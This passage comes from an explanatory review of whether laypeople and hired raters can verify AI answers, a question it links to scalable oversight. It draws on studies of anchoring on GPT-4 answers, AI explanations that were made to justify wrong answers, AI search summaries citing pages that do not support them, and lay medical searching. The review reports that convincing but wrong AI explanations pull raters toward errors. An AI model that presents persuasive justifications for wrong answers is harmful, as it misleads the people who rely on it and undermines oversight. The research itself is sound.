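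This seems to conflict with Kuehn's report that the more skilled physicians gained more from UpToDate. A simple model can account for both findings. Suppose a question requires one fact and one step of reasoning, and guesses never succeed. The chance of a right answer is then the chance of having the fact times the chance of reasoning correctly. In these invented examples, a reference gives everyone a 95% chance of having the fact.

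| Person | Has the fact without a reference | Reasons correctly | Right without a reference | Right with a reference | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| General physician | 70% | 90% | 63% | 86% | 23 |
| Medical student | 50% | 70% | 35% | 67% | 32 |
| Layperson | 10% | 20% | 2% | 19% | 17 |

The student gains most because she lacks many facts and can use most of those she finds. The specialist has nothing to look up. The layperson finds far more new facts than anyone else but can seldom use them. The model also overestimates her gain, because it assumes that she finds a fact as often as a physician does, even though she does not know what to search for.

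The numbers are illustrative, and no study here gave the same exam to laypeople, students and professionals both with and without a reference. But the model fits the poor scores of GPQA's non-experts and the biology novices. It also suggests that open-book results for trained people overstate how much a hired rater would gain from the same reference on the same questions.

Physicians who have used the open-book version describe the same limit. After ABIM introduced it in 2018, one wrote that UpToDate reduced the need to memorise facts, but that the exam still required clinical knowledge and reasoning (Lipner, 2018, *Physician Driven Change*).

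One practical response is that a non-expert could check whichever claims in an AI system's answer can be looked up and pass the rest to an expert, who would then spend less time on each answer. In the chemistry case, however, the rater would have reported that three claims were correct and that she had found the product name on a page. The answer would then pass unless the expert also looked for the unstated assumption.

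## Checking a supplied answer compared with answering unaided

Checking an answer should be easier than producing one. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but finding the factors of 8,051 takes a lot of trial and error. Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on this difference, because people who can't solve a problem might still be able to supervise a system that can.

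Checking is easier when the checker can carry out a short test that right answers pass and wrong ones fail. The multiplication and the clues in a BrowseComp question are both tests of this kind. In their study of raters checking AI answers online, Recchia and colleagues asked which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. The options differ by one word, and an online dictionary shows that one of the two words means to cry out or yell. Someone who had never heard of Lojban could settle the question in a few minutes.

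Without such a test, the checker has to redo the reasoning. To check the chatbot's answer, the chemistry rater had to work out whether a methyl group moves, just as she would have had to do unaided. The supplied answer saved her no work, and because it was wrong, it could have misled her.

### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK and gave each of them 48 two-option questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search wouldn't bring up the originals. For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They then read an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and set the slider again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and set the slider again.

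GPT-4 answered nine of the 12 questions in each subject correctly. Participants knew only that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". About half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. Ten other people researched the questions without help from AI.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) |
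|---|---|---|
| AI answer, then research | 74% | 4 |
| AI answer and research questions, then research | 73% | 6 |
| Research only (ten people) | 73% | 12 |
| Accepting every AI answer | 75% | 0 |

The research questions didn't help. For the 12 problems GPT-4 had got wrong, experts judged only 28 of the 72 questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, perhaps because the same model had written them. Among the first 67 participants, those who received the questions did slightly worse than the others (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who were offered $15 for each right answer and had somewhat different instructions.

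Seeing the AI's answer seems to have made people's scores more alike. If everyone had a 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. The group that saw only the AI's answer had a standard deviation of 4, which suggests that its members mostly gave the same answers.

Two of the ten people who worked without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of the 106. If the AI's answers had made no difference, there would have been a less than 1% chance that the two best scores both came from the group of ten. So the answers may have lowered the scores of some good researchers while raising those of weak ones. But the ten weren't randomly assigned, and with so few people, the true average for those working without AI could be from about 64% to 82%.

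### Accepting every answer as a baseline

The participants scored 74%, while accepting everything the AI said would have scored 75% and taken no time. Any method of checking needs to beat both simple deference and the rater's own unaided score.

Overall accuracy also says little about whether a rater can detect mistakes. Suppose the AI is right with probability p, and the rater accepts a share *a* of its right answers and rejects a share *b* of its wrong ones. With two options, rejecting an answer means choosing the other one, so

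accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

When p is 0.75, very different raters can all score 74%:

| Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers rejected (*b*) | Accuracy | *a* + *b* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11% | 74% | 0.06 |
| 90% | 26% | 74% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 56% | 74% | 0.36 |

The last column is 0 for anyone who accepts everything, rejects everything or decides at random, and 1 for a perfect judge. The rater in the bottom row is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although her overall accuracy is the same.

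The share of wrong answers rejected matters most, because the rater's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. It has to be considered together with the share of right answers accepted, since a rater who rejects every answer catches every mistake. Recchia and colleagues found that participants with and without the research questions did not differ significantly in accuracy on the AI's wrong answers.

### Anchoring on the supplied answer

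Participants usually became more confident in the AI's answer during their research, even when it was wrong and even though they were offered $15 per right answer. The research still helped somewhat. Between the first slider setting and the last, the odds they gave the AI's answer increased by about twice as large a factor when it was right as when it was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any claim in the AI's answer, even if the conclusion didn't depend on it. But wrong answers also contain many true claims. Suppose a background claim is true 95% of the time in right answers and 90% of the time in wrong ones. Confirming three such claims should raise the odds that the answer is right by a factor of (0.95 / 0.90)³, or about 1.18. A rater who was 75% confident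 in the answer should become about 78% confident. If she becomes 95% confident, she has given those claims far too much weight.

Software that checks answers claim by claim can have similar trouble. When the researchers adapted SAFE to questions like these, it did no better than asking a model for the answer directly.

Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. The questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones that people tend to get wrong when they search the web, for example because a general rule is easier to find than its exception. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without seeing the AI's answer.

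A common suggestion is to have people form their own view before they see the AI's. Bowman and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer before attempting the problem. Recchia's participants recorded a view first, but they had little to go on and gave the correct option an average probability of only about 53%. Recording a view that is little better than a guess probably does little to protect someone from being swayed by a confident, well-written answer.

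### Showing arguments for both sides

In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each and let them consult GPT-3.5, without web access. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, still significantly below the model's 75%.

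Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But they answered correctly more often when the model's original answer was wrong, and in general they moved less strongly towards the model's answer. The comparison on wrong answers was exploratory, so it needs repeating. There is still good reason to expect the effect, because a participant who has seen a plausible case for the other option knows that a plausible case doesn't make an answer correct.

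The researchers read the 72 conversations in which a participant chose the right answer although the model was initially wrong. In 20, the model switched to the right answer. In 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together useful information from them, or did both. The rest included apparent slips and lucky guesses. Contradictions won't be a dependable clue if later models are consistent in their mistakes.

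The model had got one of each participant's questions wrong, so participants corrected it in 72 of 192 cases, or about 38%. The overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and abandoned about 103, more than the number of wrong answers they corrected. At those rates, participants would improve on a model only if it was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

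Still, about 41% of the model answers that non-experts rejected were wrong, compared with about 20% of those they accepted. Replacing the model's answers with the non-experts' own lowered accuracy, but an expert with limited time could sensibly start by checking the rejected answers.

### Why an earlier experiment looked more hopeful

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model could outperform both the model alone and people alone. None of the participants had web access. On the MMLU exam questions, unaided people and the model each scored 57%, while people with the model scored 75%. The model alone reached only 66% with the best prompting method the researchers tried.

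Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants exchanged fewer messages with the model on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on those they got wrong (5.6). A second dataset showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That would raise accuracy even if no one spotted a mistake in the model's reasoning.

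A rough calculation shows that this strategy could produce the whole gain. After correcting for guessing, an unaided score of 57% on four-option questions means that people knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 57% of the remaining questions, the combined score would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75,

which matches the result. The close match is partly luck, since the calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know. The message counts are also weak evidence, because harder questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes.

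If the explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as models improve, because the strategy helps only if people are more accurate than the model on the questions they choose to answer themselves.

Bowman and colleagues also tested reading comprehension, where the number of messages didn't predict accuracy. Participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, while the model's best score on its own was 67%. Some participants asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the story. This let them check the model's claim quickly, which they couldn't do on the exam questions.

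Both results may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers excluded the strongest unaided participant from each test and showed participants the correct answer after every question. Seeing the answers could have taught participants when to trust the model, although their accuracy hardly changed between the first and second halves of the work.

### Answers with quotations

AI developers have tried to build this kind of check into the answers. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an early model that used a web browser to answer questions and learned from human feedback. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which supplied a quotation with each answer and declined to answer when its confidence was low. A program checked that the quotation matched the source word for word, and human raters judged whether it supported the answer.

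An exact match shows only that the source contains those words, not that the source is correct, that the passage applies to the case, or that other sources agree. A quotation of Markovnikov's rule, for instance, wouldn't have helped the chemistry rater. A medical answer could quote a trial in which a drug worked and leave out three larger trials in which it didn't.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 162 US adults, all laypeople, could check AI answers against a source. They checked 15 answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so someone who accepted every answer would have scored about 70%. Participants had either the full article, three passages picked out by a keyword search, or an explanation written by an AI model. The last two columns are calculated from the other results,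 assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group.

| Material supplied | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | 98% |

All three groups did better than they would have by accepting every answer, as one would expect when people have the relevant source and can understand it. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with AI explanations caught only about half as many mistakes as the others, while being just as confident in their judgments.

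The test put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had fairly good reason to trust the explanation. An explanation from a model that was free to disagree might have helped more. The three kinds of material worked about equally well for short facts, such as where a study took place, but for lists and summaries, participants were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanation.

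*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations made people agree with an answer more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites Fok and Weld's 2024 argument that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together, because they don't let people verify the answer. On this view, a useful explanation gives the reader something to test.

### Raters who can search

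In the study by Irons and colleagues, an answer counted as correct if it matched the article. Raters who check facts on the open web also have to find the right source. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared search results with AI explanations in experiments with 80 crowd workers. The workers relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Showing them explanations for both sides reduced this overreliance, but they still did not do significantly better than with search results.

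Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd raters researched 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and judged whether each was accurate. The answer key came from more careful human ratings, and individual crowd raters agreed with it 75.1% of the time. An AI rater that could search the web agreed with it 87.7% of the time, so accepting the AI's verdicts would have been much more accurate than relying on the crowd raters.

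But the AI rater was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences it was least confident about, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They chose the confidence cut-off partly because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

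They then tested different kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Raters who saw the AI's search results and the quotations it selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had judged incorrectly.

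This suggests that AI can help people find evidence without drawing them towards its conclusion. The AI chose the quotations, so they weren't neutral, but raters could still use them to reach a different verdict. Showing the AI's full case for each verdict side by side didn't harm raters' judgments when the AI was wrong, but it didn't improve them when the AI was right either.

Using raters with quotations for the 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, with more practiced raters, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate on the low-confidence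 sentences.

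## AI-written pages and AI search summaries as material for checking

A rater who checks a chatbot's answer online may find that an AI system also wrote the page that confirms it. A source is useful as a check only if it could have disagreed with the answer. Suppose a chatbot's answer to a two-option question has a 75% chance of being right, and the rater consults a source that is right 90% of the time. If the chatbot is right, the source agrees with it 90% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong, the source agrees only when it is wrong too, which is 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a confirmed answer is right is

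(0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose half of all such sources merely repeat the chatbot's answer. The chance of agreement is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.95 when the answer is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 when it is wrong. The probability that a confirmed answer is right becomes

(0.75 × 0.95) / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55) ≈ 0.84.

It would take about four confirmations of this kind to match one from a source known to be independent, even if each source separately had a 50% chance of being a copy.

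The calculation assumes that the rater can't tell copies from independent sources, and that independent sources make mistakes unrelated to the chatbot's. The second assumption is often too optimistic, since human authors and chatbots can both make a tempting error like the Markovnikov product. The result also depends on the number of options. With four options, a mistaken independent source would often give a different wrong answer from the chatbot's. If it chose among the three wrong options at random, its confirmation would raise the probability to 0.99. If half the sources were copies, the probability would still be only 0.85.

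Copies never contradict the chatbot's answer, so a contradiction is equally strong evidence whether or not some sources are copies. In both two-option versions, a source that contradicts the chatbot lowers the probability that the chatbot is right from 75% to 25%. But when half the sources are copies, the rater finds a contradiction for only 45% of wrong answers instead of 90%.

### How much of the web is AI-written

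In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran detectors that look for patterns typical of AI writing. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

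Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. If a detector flags a share *m* of all pages, catches a share *s* of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share is

(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 25% of all pages, the true share of AI-written pages is about 24%, because the missed pages and false alarms nearly cancel out. But if it flags 8% of government pages, the true share is only about 3.5%, and most of the flagged pages are false alarms.

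Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. They estimated the false-alarm rate from pages archived before 2022, when hardly any could have been AI-written, and the rate of missed AI text from samples of known origin. They let both rates vary by language, and let the false-alarm rate also vary by type of site. One of their detectors caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so they used it only for English. Their error range, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks narrow for something this hard to measure, especially since new models may write in ways the detectors' test samples don't cover.

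Other estimates differ partly because they count different things. A Pew study gives the share of English-language pages that one detector flags, without correcting for the detector's errors. Graphite looked only at newly published English-language articles and found a steep rise in AI writing that levelled off from early 2025. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) cites a 2025 Ahrefs study that found AI content in 74% of new pages. The share across the whole web could still be much lower, because many existing pages are older than AI writing tools.

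The 24% also can't be read as the share of pages that are useless as a check, because it includes pages whose authors used a model to polish their own text. A chemist who publishes her own measurement and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar is still an independent source. Human-written pages may not be independent, because people copy each other, as the textbook authors did when they repeated a misprinted melting point. A checker needs to know where a claim came from, which AI detectors don't identify.

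She will also find less AI text on well-linked sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the highest-ranked group, which includes large platforms and institutions such as Wikimedia, whose English Wikipedia bans most AI-written text. It appeared on 27.5% of pages in the lowest-ranked group, which is mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Search engines tend to favour well-linked sites, so the top results for a popular topic probably contain less AI text than the web as a whole. A search for an obscure compound may lead her to poorly linked sites, where AI text is more common.

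### How one mistake becomes several sources

Suppose the owner of a study-help site asks a chatbot for a page of worked chemistry answers and publishes it without checking. The page gives 3-bromo-2,2-dimethylbutane as the main product of the rater's reaction. A search engine indexes the page, which ranks well when the rater searches for the compound because few other pages name it. The engine's AI summary draws on the page and links to it, and so does a second chatbot that searches the web. The rater now finds the same answer in the page, the summary and the second chatbot's reply, but all three repeat the first chatbot's mistake.

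A mistake on an AI-written page can also reappear in a later model's answers without a link to that page, because developers train new models largely on text from the web. Two models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistake separately, and pages written with either would then agree without any copying.

Even a careful reader may be unable to trace the common source. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The cited pages supported most of the chatbots' claims, but a "non-trivial fraction" matched pages the chatbots had retrieved without citing.

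### How a search engine produces a summary

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe how Google produces its AI Overviews, the best-studied AI search summaries:

1. The user enters a query, and Google's software decides whether to show a summary.
2. The software retrieves web pages and other data, using Google's ranking system and its database of facts.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model writes an answer from this material.
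4. The software adds links to pages that are meant to support the answer.

An AI search summary can go wrong at each step. The query may contain a false assumption, or the retrieved pages may be about a slightly different case. The model can also misstate a good source. One overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but its sources described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The linked pages may also not support the text. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

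Google has claimed that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model works from retrieved pages. Two audits in 2026 tested how well the cited pages support the text. Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, used trending searches. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), at Northwestern University, used health questions in *Does the Citation Matter?*

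| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Queries | 55,393 trending searches, half of them about sports | 3,611 health questions, often long |
| Searches with a summary | 13.7% | 96.4% |
| Checked claims that the cited pages supported | 89.0% | about 56.7% |

The subject matter doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, though in only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues asked more complicated questions and used a stricter program to judge support. The program accepted only 47.1% of the linked statements, and they raised the estimate to 56.7% after comparing its results with people's judgments on 100 statements. Because this comparison was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues also checked each claim against every page cited in the overview,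 which gave each claim more chances of being supported.

Their own estimate that 11% of claims were unsupported may be too high, because they didn't read the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every claim they might have supported, it would fall to about 5.3%.

### Whether the summaries are accurate

Agnoli and colleagues also tested whether the overviews were correct and complete. They took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. They lost accuracy points mostly for missing content rather than false statements. The physicians wrote the criteria for longer chatbot replies, so a short summary probably scores lower on completeness than it should.

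For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. Of the overviews on these questions, 22.2% contained at least one such claim. In one case, the error to avoid was checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The overviews did better in emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases and failing to do so in about 21.

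An AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. On a sample of 3,000 answers that physicians had graded, it agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, so its averages are probably a reasonable guide.

Some advice is sensible in most situations but bad in the one the user is asking about. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed answers from ChatGPT and AI Overviews to public health professionals and to people who had looked for information about vaccines, opioid addiction or partner violence. One professional pointed out that telling an abusive partner about new boundaries can provoke more abuse. A layperson could find many reputable pages that recommend setting boundaries in a relationship, much as the chemistry rater found a correct account of Markovnikov's rule.

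Agnoli and colleagues expected overviews with well-supported statements to be more accurate, but found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without links scored about as well as those with links. Errors in the automated measures would hide a weak relationship, though probably not a strong one. One explanation they suggest, which their data can't test, is that the system writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it. Such pages would be poor checks for the same reason as the copies in the Bayes example, since the system would have passed over any page that disagreed.

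### What people do when a summary appears

Few people open the cited pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data shared by 900 US adults. On pages with an AI summary, people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on a search result in 15% of visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) gives the same figures but notes that they don't show that summaries caused the difference. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need only a short answer.

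Agarwal and Sen (2026) addressed this problem with an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. More than 1,000 US adults installed a browser extension that secretly hid AI Overviews from a randomly chosen group for two weeks. On searches that would normally show an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 outside links per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The two groups behaved alike on other searches. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* revises the estimated drop in clicks from 38% to 39.8%.

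The share of searches without any click to an outside site rose from 54% to 72%, so in about 18 of every 100 such searches, a person who would have opened a page no longer did. That person missed any disagreement on the page unless it appeared in the snippet under the link.

Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft point out in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* that a search can succeed without a click. Someone looking for a museum's opening hours may find them in the summary. But people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were about equally satisfied with and without overviews, so they don't seem to have gained much. Their satisfaction also doesn't show whether the answers they believed were right.

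### When the summary is wrong

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) tested how a wrong AI summary affects people's answers. They asked 261 people one of three yes/no questions about a medical treatment, such as whether traction helps low back pain, and let them search for as long as they liked. One group saw only ordinary links. Another also saw an AI summary that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. Of the people with only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those with the wrong summary, who were just as confident.

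A third group saw the same wrong summary and could also talk to a chatbot that coached them in judging sources without giving answers. They were right 52.2% of the time, which wasn't clearly different from the rate for the group with only links. They spent about three minutes on average talking to the chatbot, and only 42% of them then opened any search results, compared with 85% of people with only links. Across all three groups, people who opened a result were right more often (62% against 40%), but they may have been more careful to begin with.

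Ordinary search results were not a very good check either. About twice as many snippets answered only "yes" as answered only "no", although "no" was correct for two of the three treatments. Across the groups, 89% of people were right about melatonin for jet lag, where the answer is yes, but only 33% were right about traction, where the answer is no. This fits White's earlier finding that search engines favour pages with positive answers to medical questions.

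### When a summary is better than the alternative

The experiment shows how much a wrong summary can hurt, but the researchers made every summary wrong. If most summaries are right, laypeople may still do better with them than with what they would have found by themselves. In controlled experiments reviewed in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people using language models and people using web search were about equally accurate on average. Those using a model tended to accept its first answer, even on tasks where the model was often wrong.

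Summaries can spare people some bad pages. Xu and colleagues found that 14% of the links in AI Overviews led to social media, forums and video sites, compared with half of the links on the ordinary first page of results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page. But the top three results were slightly more credible than the overview's sources, and Agnoli and colleagues found the same for the top five. Overviews therefore don't improve source quality for people who stick to the top few links, but they may improve it a lot for someone who would have scrolled down to a Facebook post.

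AI systems may help more with wording the query. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots turned long requests into short queries, often ran several, and took new search terms from the pages they had found. The chemistry rater could describe her whole reaction in ordinary words, and the system might find the phrase "carbocation rearrangement" and search for that next. With an ordinary search engine, she would have to notice the phrase herself. This helps non-experts, though the chatbot that gave her the wrong answer may also miss the phrase.

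Whether summaries help overall depends on how often they are right and how much the correct ones help. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy was 43% with a wrong summary and 66% without one. With those figures, if a correct summary raised accuracy to 85%, summaries would help overall as long as more than about 54% were right. If a correct summary raised it to only 75%, about 71% would have to be right. Reaching that rate isn't especially hard for simple questions, but it may be for the ones experts find difficult.

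## Laypeople judging medical cases with search and symptom checkers

A person who develops chest pain at home has to make two expert-level judgments: what is causing the pain and how soon she needs care. Doctors call the second judgment triage. She can get it right without a diagnosis, because severe chest pain with breathlessness needs emergency care whatever the cause. Researchers therefore usually score diagnosis and triage separately.

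### Twelve minutes on the internet

In April 2019, Levine and Mehrotra gave 5,000 US adults one of 48 case vignettes each and asked them to imagine it happening to a close family member. Each vignette had fewer than 50 words, in language a sixth-grader could read. The set included common illnesses and dangerous ones such as heart attacks, but nothing very obscure. Equal numbers of cases needed emergency care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and only self-care.

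Participants named the three most likely diagnoses and chose one of the four levels of care. They then searched the internet however they liked, for about 12 minutes on average, and answered again. For comparison, 21 primary care physicians at Harvard judged the cases without the internet.

| | Laypeople before searching | Laypeople after searching | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among three guesses | 49.8% | 54.0% | 95.7% |
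| Correct triage | 74.5% | 74.1% | 91.2% |

Searching closed about 9% of the gap between laypeople and physicians on diagnosis and none of it on triage. These cases were also much easier than the two that computer science students did badly on in Chevalier and Dosso's study.

The laypeople's triage score of 74.5% overstates their accuracy because it only separates the two more urgent levels from the two less urgent ones. Someone who would wait until tomorrow to see a doctor about a heart attack is scored as correct. A coin toss would score 50%, so the score corrected for guessing is about 0.49.

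The answer key, though, seems sound. Levine and Mehrotra, both internists, set it, and the physicians agreed with nearly all of their diagnoses. The physicians all worked at one university, so doctors elsewhere might have agreed a little less often, but a faulty key can't explain much of a 42-point gap.

People were better at recognizing emergencies than at diagnosing them. Before searching, they chose the right triage for 87.0% of emergencies but the right diagnosis for only 40.4%. For self-care cases, they got the triage right 69.3% of the time and the diagnosis right 67.4% of the time. The most worrying mistakes are the 13% of emergencies they triaged incorrectly. Searching made no significant difference to triage at any level of urgency.

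### Who changed their answers

After searching, 9.6% of participants went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and 5.4% went from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 percentage points. Participants therefore corrected about 19% of their wrong diagnoses and abandoned about 11% of their right ones. The physicians in McKibbon and colleagues' study corrected about twice as large a share of their mistakes, but they were answering yes/no questions, so changing a wrong answer always made it right. A layperson who drops a wrong diagnosis still has to find the right one among many.

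Levine and Mehrotra report that 85% of participants stayed "anchored" on their original diagnosis, and suggest that people may search for support for what they already think. But the 85% probably includes people who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, because the 746 people counted as changing their diagnosis are exactly the 478 who went from wrong to right plus the 268 who went from right to wrong.

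Of the participants, 2,222 were right both times and had no reason to change their answers. Another 2,032, about 41% of all participants, were wrong both times. Some of them may have ignored good information, while others may have followed bad information from one wrong answer to another. A warning about confirmation bias might help those who ignored good information, but not those who followed bad information.

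Everyone in the study searched, so there was no control group to compare with, and we can't tell how many triage answers would have changed without searching. On triage, 6.2% of participants went from wrong to right and 6.6% from right to wrong. If a third of participants had been unsure, learned nothing from the search, and answered afresh with the same 74% accuracy, about 6.4% of all participants would have moved in each direction, very close to both observed figures. Searching may have helped some people with triage and harmed others, but these results are not evidence that it did either.

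The changes in diagnosis are too lopsided for the same explanation. Still, people might list three better possibilities on a second try even without searching, so the true benefit of searching could be smaller than 4.2 points. The benefit could also be different today, because people in 2019 didn't see AI summaries, which contain both useful advice and errors, above their search results.

Average confidence was 3.8 out of 5 both before and after searching, and average anxiety stayed at 3.3. Searching therefore didn't produce the inflated sense of knowledge that Fisher and colleagues found, or the panic that some doctors expect.

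Experience of illness seems to have helped more than searching did. After adjustment for other characteristics, people in poor health were right about the diagnosis 16 percentage points more often than people in excellent health, and people with more than two chronic diseases were right 7 points more often than those with none. People who have been ill have presumably learned from doctors as well as from their symptoms. Education had no statistically clear effect, but the comparison group, people without a high school diploma, had only 103 members.

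### When the searcher lacks only a name

Searching helped much more in *Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* (2019), a Dutch study of 155 adults. Each person received a picture or description of one of four common, mostly harmless conditions:

- xanthelasma, yellowish patches near the eyelids
- seborrheic keratosis, a brown, wart-like growth on the skin
- carpal tunnel syndrome, in which a squeezed nerve makes the hand tingle or go numb
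- benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, in which certain head movements set off dizziness.

Accuracy rose from 11% to 44%, with about 35% of participants going from wrong to right and 3% from right to wrong. The low starting score left plenty of room for improvement. The conditions also have distinctive signs but names that few laypeople know, so a searcher who describes the signs may find the name without much medical reasoning.

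The participants came from a consumer association's survey panel and 65% had a high level of education, so they were not typical patients. The 155 do not include another 34 people who said they recognised the condition and so skipped the search. Only nine of those 34 were right, so the group would probably have gained from searching.

The researchers sorted the searches into three strategies: exploring symptoms ("brown, hump, crust on skin"), narrowing the search to a general area ("skin conditions"), and testing a suspected diagnosis ("melanoma").

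| Strategy | Share of participants | Correct diagnosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring symptoms | 66% | 50% |
| Narrowing to a general area | 12% | 33% |
| Testing a suspected diagnosis | 23% | 31% |

The study recommends that doctors tell their patients to search for symptoms. But that strategy may look better partly because of case difficulty, since people chose different strategies for different cases. Many who saw the brown growth feared skin cancer, and 61% of them tested a suspected diagnosis. That case was also the hardest, and only 20% of people were right at the end.

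About 27 of the 36 or so people who tested a diagnosis had this case. If all 36 had done as well as the average participant with a comparable case, about 28% would have been right, which is close to the actual 31%. Accuracy also differed between the two written cases, even though 92% of people explored symptoms in each. For carpal tunnel syndrome, 68% got the diagnosis right, compared with only about a quarter for vertigo. After the researchers adjusted for the case and other factors, strategy made no significant difference.

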